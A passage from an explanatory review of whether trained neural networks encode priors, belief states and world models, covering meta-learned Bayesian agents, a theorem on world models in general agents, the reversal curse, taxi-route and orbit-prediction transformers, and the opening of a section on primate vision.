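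The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A so that the two then move through corresponding states and give the same outputs. The researchers gave both agents the same history, fitted a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's, and ran the second agent from the translated state. If its outputs matched the first agent's, the simulation was good. They did this in both directions for each task.

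The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks didn't always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks keep more information than they need. For example, a network may be in one state after heads, tails, heads and in another after tails, heads, heads. The optimal agent is in the same state after both, and no translation can turn that one state into two.

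The success in translating networks' states into the optimal agent's states shows less than it seems to. Untrained networks' states, particularly in the slot-machine tasks, could often be translated about as well as those of trained networks, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. If a network's state preserves the history and its answers are already optimal, translating the state into counts and reading off the optimal answer must work. Translating in the reverse direction is more demanding, because it also requires the network to treat histories with the same counts alike. The mixed results there suggest that some networks gave nearly optimal answers without adopting the optimal agent's compact memory.

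Unlike the classifier in the conjecture, the networks in the prediction tasks learn to predict their own future inputs, so learning the distribution of inputs is part of their goal. They develop a running summary of evidence about the hidden setting, although this summary was not a training target. The next section discusses whether transformers contain similar summaries, called belief states. Bayes-optimality also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training and obtained agents that, unlike Bayes-optimal agents, were sensitive to risk and to how little they knew about a situation.

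The comparison of states does not show where the prior is. For coins with uniformly distributed biases, the prior supplies the 1 and the 2 in the formula. If the coins were mostly close to fair, these numbers might instead be 10 and 20, and the prediction after heads, tails, heads would fall from 0.60 to 12/23, or about 0.52. The numbers stay the same from episode to episode, so a network does not need to keep them in its changing state. They could be spread across its weights, mixed with everything else it has learned.

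### Changing how common the bears are

Optimal answers can't show whether a network stores a prior and a likelihood separately, because a direct mapping such as model A can produce the same answers. Even if the network does store them, its answers don't determine which ones, because the same answers are optimal in both bear worlds. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, call this problem "model indeterminacy" and argue that any computation counts as probabilistic inference under some generative model.

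Some researchers respond by requiring the prior to be the correct one for the environment. Lippl and colleagues find this unconvincing, because statisticians often work with a wrong generative model and their models are still considered probabilistic. The requirement also fails to exclude direct mappings, since a well-trained mapping gives optimal answers in the environment it was trained on.

A better approach is to change how common each hidden state is, leave p(x|z) alone, and see whether the network adjusts without relearning everything. Suppose that teddies in World 1 fall from half of all bears to 20 per cent, while 80 per cent of teddies and 20 per cent of real bears still make small images. Bayes' rule gives

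p(teddy|small) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.50

p(teddy|large) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

Both answers change, although only one fact about the world has. An experimenter could therefore retrain a model briefly on small images alone and then test it on large ones:

| | p(teddy\|small) | p(teddy\|large) |
|---|---|---|
| Every model before the change | 0.80 | 0.20 |
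| Correct answers after the change | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Look-up table with two separate entries | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Separate prior and likelihood, only the prior adjusted | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Feedback on one entry of the look-up table corrects that entry and leaves the other unchanged. Logistic regression falls in between. If x is 1 for small images and 0 for large ones, gradient descent on small images changes the weight w and the constant b by equal amounts, and the change in b also affects the output for large images. A network that moves part of the way to the right answer may therefore be doing no more than an ordinary classifier does.

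A network could get a perfect score without having a full likelihood. The correct change divides the odds of a teddy by 4 for every image. Logistic regression can make this change by lowering b from −log 4 to −log 16 and keeping w at log 16, without storing how often teddies make small images. An engineer who knows the old and new priors can correct any accurate classifier in the same way, by multiplying each class probability by the new prior over the old one and rescaling. For a small image, 0.8 × 0.2/0.5 and 0.2 × 0.8/0.5 are both 0.32, so the corrected probability is 0.5. The adjustment requires the ratio of the two likelihoods, which can be calculated from the conditional distribution and the old prior. The test therefore shows whether something in the network can be adjusted like a prior, but not whether the network represents how common each image is.

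The feedback is also ambiguous. If half of all small images now show teddies, the prior may have changed, or teddies and real bears may have started to produce small images equally often. The network needs some indication of which change occurred. An experimenter could provide this by training it on many episodes in which only the prior varies, but adjusting to a new prior would then be part of the training goal, so success would no longer be emergent. *Bayesian inference is facilitated by modular neural networks with different time scales* (2022) reports that networks trained on a Bayesian task were more accurate when a separate, suitably slow module helped to represent the prior. This is some evidence that separate storage is useful, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier would develop it.

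Orhan and Ma ran the complementary test by changing the reliability of the evidence, and therefore the likelihood. They describe the result as a limited form of "Bayesian transfer". They also acknowledge that their networks need retraining from scratch after fairly ordinary changes, such as a new target or a different number of distractors in visual search.

Lippl and colleagues propose two requirements for a probabilistic representation, neither of which depends on knowing the generative model. The representation should encode uncertainty in the same way whatever its cause, such as fog or darkness. It should also make new tasks easier to learn than a non-probabilistic representation would. Orhan and Ma's frozen hidden layer partly meets the second requirement, since a new network could use its uncertainty for a third reading. But all the uncertainty in that experiment came from the strength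 of the input, so it didn't test different causes.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A classifier answers one kind of question, but an agent that pursues many different goals in the same environment has to answer many questions about it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if it was trained only to act.

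A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can see the full state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from a goal and what has happened so far.

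The goals are sequences of sub-goals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate.

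To extract one transition probability, a researcher picks a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, then offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take action a in state s a fixed number of times, returning to s in between. One goal requires the action to lead to s′ at most r times, and the other requires more than r times. The researcher words the goals so that the agent's first action commits it to one of them, then raises r step by step to find where the agent switches.

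Suppose the true probability of success is 0.3 and there are ten trials. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so when the threshold is three, the agent bets on at most three. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of about 0.3 for the probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might already switch at two, because the worse bet's 38 per cent chance of winning is more than 60 per cent of the better bet's 62 per cent chance. It couldn't switch at one or wait until four. With more trials, the same failure rate causes less error in the estimate.

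The theorem limits the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the limit is about 0.065. A failure rate of 0.5 raises it to 0.092, but making the goals a hundred times deeper then lowers it to 0.009. So an agent that often fails must still encode accurate probabilities if it can handle deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit for the perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

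Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents whose goals extend only to the next step. To act well, such an agent must identify the action most likely to lead to a desired state, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. It would choose the same action whether the success rates of its two options were 90 and 50 per cent or 60 and 50 per cent. Likewise, a classifier never has to compare how common images are in order to name the objects in them, although it does output probabilities.

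Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted probabilities fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but a low average failure rate was enough for the error to fall this way in this small environment.

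### What the agent has to know

The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, and the goals don't reveal the transition probabilities, so the information must come from the agent. This avoids the indeterminacy that Lippl and colleagues describe. Richens and colleagues note that older theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, whereas their procedure has to recover the environment's true probabilities. They also say the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

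The result is less surprising given the goals used in the proof, which are close to direct questions about the probability. In the example with ten trials, the agent could store a list with "more than r" for r from 0 to 2 and "at most r" from 3 upwards. This list encodes 0.3 almost as directly as writing the number down. Like the tic-tac-toe look-up table, it contains the information without being organised as a model.

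*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state. Cifuentes observes that after the first action, an agent can satisfy these goals as well as any other agent by moving at random, since it will eventually come back to s and there is no deadline. It only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

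In the extension to hidden states, an agent to which every state looks the same must still know the transition probabilities to be optimal, because the goals refer to the real states. It can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such an environment wouldn't need a world model. It is still unknown which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases.

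Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, with probability Pʳ, and k failures in a row, with probability (1 − P)ᵏ. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures to one success (0.343 against 0.3), but one success to four failures (0.3 against 0.240). These two choices alone show that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't act at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

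Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This limits the argument that deeper goals guarantee ever greater accuracy. It is consistent with the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth and whose proof requires the agent to succeed at only a small set of goals.

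Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent one transition at a time, so that a failure in an irrelevant part of the environment doesn't spoil the guarantee everywhere else. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With n = 100, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.3, this is about 0.017, compared with 0.067 in the original theorem, but the part that depends on P does not shrink as goals get deeper. The procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore show which parts of a known environment an agent has mastered, but a researcher can't use the certificate to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

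## Next-token predictors that hold more and less than their goal suggests

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each prediction is a conditional distribution, like a classifier's output, but it covers the next piece of the text rather than a separate label. Together, the predictions define a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every possible text, so the model's goal is generative. Some networks trained this way contain information that their training data never state explicitly, while others fail to answer questions that a joint distribution would answer.

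### From next tokens to whole texts

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text with n tokens is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose every text describes a bear from World 1 in two words, first the kind of bear and then the size of its image. A network predicts "teddy" as the first word with probability 0.5, and "small" after "teddy" with probability 0.8. The text "teddy small" therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, the same as in the table for World 1. The same multiplication gives the exact probabilities of the other three texts, so a network whose next-token predictions are all correct represents the whole joint distribution.

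*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places language models entirely within generative modelling. Next-token training maximises the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which equals log p(x) for the whole text. If part of the text is a label or an answer, the model also represents p(x, y), which is how the label-first classifiers of Kasa and colleagues work.

Engineers often change the goal later. To turn a language model into an assistant, they fine-tune it on prompt-response pairs, training it to predict only the responses. Nie and colleagues note that this stage models p(response|prompt) instead of p(x). An assistant's training can have a generative stage followed by a conditional one.

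Training with the chain rule also doesn't determine what the network predicts after "small", because no text in the two-word world begins with that word. The joint distribution does determine p(teddy|small), but calculating it takes the probabilities of two texts and a division. A network can therefore give every text the right probability and still predict the wrong next word when someone types "small".

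### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process is a simple model of text with an unobserved cause. It has a hidden state z that changes at random and emits a token at each step. The best predictor tracks p(z|tokens so far), which researchers call its belief state.

Take a process with two hidden states. State 1 emits the token A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, while state 2 emits A with probability 0.3. After each token, the process switches to the other state with probability 0.2. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees an A. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for state 2. Dividing by the total of 0.60 gives state 1 a probability of 0.75. The process may then have switched, so the belief in state 1 for the next step is

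0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The probability of another A is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69. If the next token is a B instead, the same steps lower the belief to about 0.33.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict tokens comes to encode such beliefs. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an optimal observer can reach in Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from the process, computed the optimal belief after every possible sequence, and fitted a linear probe from the network's 64 final-layer activations to these beliefs. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

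A flexible enough fit can produce many patterns, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern remained when they fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the target pattern but breaks its link to the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training, so the pattern wasn't a by-product of the architecture.

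Mess3 can't show that the network holds more than it needs for its next prediction. In the two-state example, the probability of an A is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the belief in state 1, so a network that stored only its prediction would also store the belief. In Mess3, too, different beliefs lead to different predictions.

In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins midway and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed one. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second.

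For the experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The distances between belief states, as the probe read them from the network, matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. No single layer held them all, and the final layer had lost many of them, so the probe had to read all the layers together.

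Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one. This argument is strongest for a recurrent network, which has to carry everything it will need from step to step. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens, so it could compute the belief later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are less obvious for transformers. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation is therefore a finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from good prediction alone.

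This network resembles model D, with p(x) in its outputs and p(z|x) in its activations, although no training example included z. But the tokens don't determine which process produced them, since infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect the network's beliefs to be about the states of a minimal process, which may not be the one that produced the tokens.

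The processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens. A process behind ordinary language would have far more states than a network has activations, so the network would have to compress any beliefs about them. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

Later papers examine how networks update beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm in which attention, the operation that combines information from different positions, carries out a constrained form of belief updating. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) is a benchmark that adds interventions. It tests whether a network's activations encode a set of discrete states proposed by a researcher. On new data, the states must follow one another as they do in the known process,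 and changing the activations from one state to another must change the network's predictions accordingly. The benchmark also includes an untrained transformer for comparison.

### A fact learned in one direction

Language models can also lack something that a joint distribution would provide. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Each set had 30 facts in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions:

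| Order in training | Correct, question in the same order (%) | Correct, question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

For facts written with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on more facts didn't help, and neither did including other facts in both orders. But the models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt.

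Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This result is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. But base models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

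A joint distribution over names and descriptions determines the probability of each given the other. Suppose 30 names are equally likely, and a model gives Barrington's description a probability of 0.5 after her name and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of her name given the description is 0.5/(0.5 + 29 × 0.0001), or about 0.99. A researcher could calculate this from the model's forward predictions by scoring the sentence with each name in turn. In that sense the model's outputs contain the reverse fact, even if the model can't answer the reverse question directly.

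Next-token training aims at a joint distribution over strings, not facts, so a network can fit its training data perfectly without being able to reverse a fact. If "Barrington directed the film" occurs in the data and "the film's director is Barrington" doesn't, the fit is the same whatever the network predicts after "the film's director is". The chain rule leaves the same gap in the two-word world. Berglund and colleagues answer that people often state a fact in both orders, so seeing one order should make the other more probable. A model that had fully learned the distribution of human writing would have picked up that pattern too.

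### How later models got around the curse

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. The form of the question also matters. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that models could answer multiple-choice questions in both orders if the training texts put names before descriptions, but in neither order if the descriptions came first.

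LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a masked diffusion model and doesn't predict from left to right. Training hides a random proportion of tokens, and the network predicts them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write a text, LLaDA starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Its training objective bounds log p(x), so the goal is still generative, but the network has to predict early tokens from later ones as well as the reverse.

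Nie and colleagues gave models a line of a poem and asked for the next or the previous one:

| Model | Next line correct (%) | Previous line correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's scores in the two directions are much closer together, mostly because it does worse than Qwen on the next line. It beats Qwen on the previous line by only 4.4 points. The models also differ in size and training data.

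*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a network in both directions does not fully explain why it can answer in both directions. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the network to recover A when B is to its right. In the reversed question, "B is …", B is to the left of the missing word, an arrangement the network never saw for this fact.

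Jeon and colleagues work out the connection for a network with one layer. There, B's contribution to the score of A is

α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and α is how much attention the blank position pays to B. Only α depends on where the words stand. If Y is 4 and α is 0.6 in the trained order and 0.4 in the reverse order, the contributions are 2.4 and 1.6. A training step that raises Y to 5 raises them to 3.0 and 2.0, so the reversed question benefits as well. This requires the network to pay attention to B in both orders. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores are positively correlated on average, under an assumption about the activations that they describe as an idealisation. They also found signs of the predicted effects in LLaDA and in another large diffusion model, Dream.

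Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such training gives a network a single representation of the fact. They compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training on masked text. Ordinary training left reversal accuracy near zero, even with a 2025 model, Gemma-3 4B. BERT, an older network that predicts masked words, reached 86.4 per cent on invented celebrities. Gemma reached 45.0 per cent when each training sentence followed a copy of itself with some words masked. When the researchers stopped masking the first-named item, the networks no longer had to recover it from the rest of the sentence, and accuracy fell to zero for both.

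Inside the networks, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. In Gemma, the probe failed to separate these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the networks store the two directions as separate entries, though a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

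This fits the analysis of Jeon and colleagues better than it may appear to. The formula has separate values for the evidence that B gives for A, Y(A, B), and the evidence that A gives for B, Y(B, A). Neither depends on word order, but each must be learned separately. Left-to-right training on "A is B" strengthens only Y(B, A), while masking strengthens both. A network that passes the reversal test may therefore have learned two conditional distributions rather than one joint distribution. Two conditionals learned separately can even be incompatible, meaning that no joint distribution has both.

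*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* suggests that the curse arises because transformers' representations of concepts are inconsistent and entangled with one another. It presents a different design that learns to reverse facts without specially prepared data or access to later words.

Larger commercial models have improved in other ways, such as by reasoning before they answer. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* tests 13 language models with questions that include both directions of each fact. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of those directly. When the models could reason first, the failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent. These figures cover recall in general, not just reversed questions. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found that reasoning helps with simple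 facts partly because a model writes down related facts that prompt the right answer. A model that can't get from a mother to her son might, for example, list some actors and recall their mothers. It would then be using forward predictions to answer a reversed question, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule in words.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A network's predictions can also be nearly perfect one step at a time without being consistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third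 from random walks.

Nearly every turn that the networks ranked first was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why this is weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore devised tests that check further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the network's output meets this condition. The distinction score is for routes that lead to different places. Some continuations are possible after only one of the two routes, and the score measures how many of these the network correctly identifies.

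| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map from each network's routes. Even for the random-walk network, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added to match the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They found similar inconsistencies in networks trained on games of Othello and in large language models that solved seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression.

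The detour results are partly unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes, because their training data never include a route with a wrong turn in the middle. Such a network could represent the distribution of shortest routes perfectly without learning the map, and so have no sensible continuation after a detour. This objection doesn't apply to the random-walk network, whose training data include detours of every kind. It failed only when detours were much more frequent. With three quarters of its turns replaced, 74 per cent of its routes were valid, or 51 per cent if the replacement was always the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

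Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell when the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten. For intersections they had not used to fit the probe, they could also predict the next intersection from the current one and a legal turn 89.2 per cent of the time.

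Unlike Shai and colleagues, they then intervened on the activations. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. Adding the direction for a random intersection had this effect in only 8 per cent of cases, so the network uses its record of where the taxi is.

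Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the network stores this record. The directions for some 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. On unusual routes the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal along a neighbouring direction can become stronger than it. The test routes were unusually long, with start and destination typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. The same problem affects the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the activations showed the same, correct intersection after both routes. The network still failed the test on 94 of these pairs because it made errors later, during the continuations.

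When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Mistaken positions explain some of the failures, but perhaps not all. The reply also covers only the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, so those networks seem to lack a good map.

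Both papers are right about the random-walk network, one about its outputs and the other about its activations. The outputs define a probability distribution over routes, which on long trips includes impossible ones. The activations contain a nearly complete map, but the network uses it unreliably. Neither result conflicts with Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models in agents, which covers only agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals.

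### Orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999.

They tested what the network learned easily rather than probing its activations. They fine-tuned it on a few examples of a new quantity and looked at how it extended the pattern. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented this relationship should need few examples to predict forces. Given 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system, this network predicted the rest poorly.

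Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19m₁, and three of the five didn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

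A small planet's positions don't reveal the force on it, because its mass barely affects its orbit. Two such planets can follow the same path while the sun pulls on one of them ten times as hard. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both move noticeably, and again found no sign of Newton's law.

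The same kind of test on Othello showed what networks may learn instead. After being fine-tuned to predict the board, a network often predicted a wrong board that still had the right legal next moves. Across several architectures, networks tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same moves. This may be compatible with the results of Shai and colleagues, whose transformer kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token, because many of those distinctions had disappeared by the final layer, and fine-tuning builds on what arrives there. Beckmann and colleagues found an intermediate case in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions but remained distinguishable.

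*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, but nothing in the input showed which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances too imprecise for any force law.

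They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. If it is given only two positions, it has to work from the local pull of the sun. The long-history networks predicted more accurately, so the prediction goal does not favour the force law. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions give the same orbits and therefore the same p(x), just as many hidden Markov processes can generate the same tokens.

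The result for short histories is also less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

In these simulations, a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the sun at a rate of 1 and Δt is 0.2, so the pull shifts its next position by 0.04 from a straight line. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration, and hence the direction and components of the force, as a linear combination of three positions. The network receives two of them and predicts the third. A linear probe could therefore read the force components from a network that predicts well, whether or not it computes a force as a separate quantity. This doesn't apply to the strength of the force, which isn't a linear function of its components. Liu and colleagues simplified the task by using a single time step and the same sun throughout,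 and they didn't intervene on the activations.

### What "has learned the distribution" can mean

Researchers usually use this phrase to mean that a model's average loss on new text is close to the lowest possible. This loss measures next-token predictions, averaged over the prefixes that occur in the data. By the chain rule, small errors in these predictions add up over a text. If each token's log-probability is on average 0.01 too low, the log-probability of a 1,000-token text is about 10 too low, and the model underestimates the text's probability by a factor of roughly 22,000. A model that writes convincing text can therefore still give poor probabilities for whole documents.

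Rare prefixes hardly affect the average loss. If a prefix accounts for one token in a million, and the prediction after it is 10 units of log-probability worse than the best possible one, the average loss rises by 0.00001. Prefixes that never occur don't affect it at all. A model can therefore have low loss and still produce nonsense after a reversed fact or an unfamiliar detour. Improving on such prompts may require different training data, not just a better fit to the old data.

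The phrase can justify using a model to sample typical texts or to compare the probabilities of similar ones, as long as the texts resemble its training data. It doesn't justify concluding that the model can answer every question whose answer follows from the distribution, since some answers require summing over many texts, which no single prediction does. It also doesn't identify the hidden causes of the data. Even a perfect model of Manhattan's shortest taxi routes could omit any street that no shortest route uses.

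## Primate vision, a system whose goal is unknown

Unlike the networks in the earlier sections, the primate visual system was shaped by evolution and experience, without anyone choosing an objective for it. Researchers can propose a computational goal for the system, but they have no training code to check it against. They have to use the animal's behaviour and recordings of a tiny share of its neurons to work out what the system contains and how it computes.

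Vision scientists have argued for decades about whether primate vision is discriminative or generative. In 2020 the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference introduced a format in which opponents spell out their disagreement and plan how to make progress on it. Researchers from both camps started such a collaboration on vision at an online event in September 2021. DiCarlo, Haefner and colleagues (2021), in *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations*, asked how the brain uses the two approaches together rather than which one it uses. A symposium followed in 2023. The 2024 paper by Peters and colleagues came out of the same collaboration, and its 13 authors are split roughly equally between the two camps.

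### The case for each side

On the discriminative view, an animal needs to learn a few facts about a scene quickly, such as whether something is alive. The visual system extracts these facts through a series of mostly feedforward steps, without working out how common each scene is or how it might have looked. Deep networks trained to name objects show that such a system can work. They also predict brain recordings well, and the order of their layers roughly matches the order of visual areas in the brain. Early layers best predict primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, and late layers best predict inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. At the 2021 event, according to the Simons Foundation report, the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo said that generative accounts needed a model that could process real images before anyone could test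 them against such data. At the time, generative models could handle only toy problems. Diffusion models have since narrowed the gap with discriminative networks, and Peters and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a diffusion model predicted activity across visual cortex with high accuracy.

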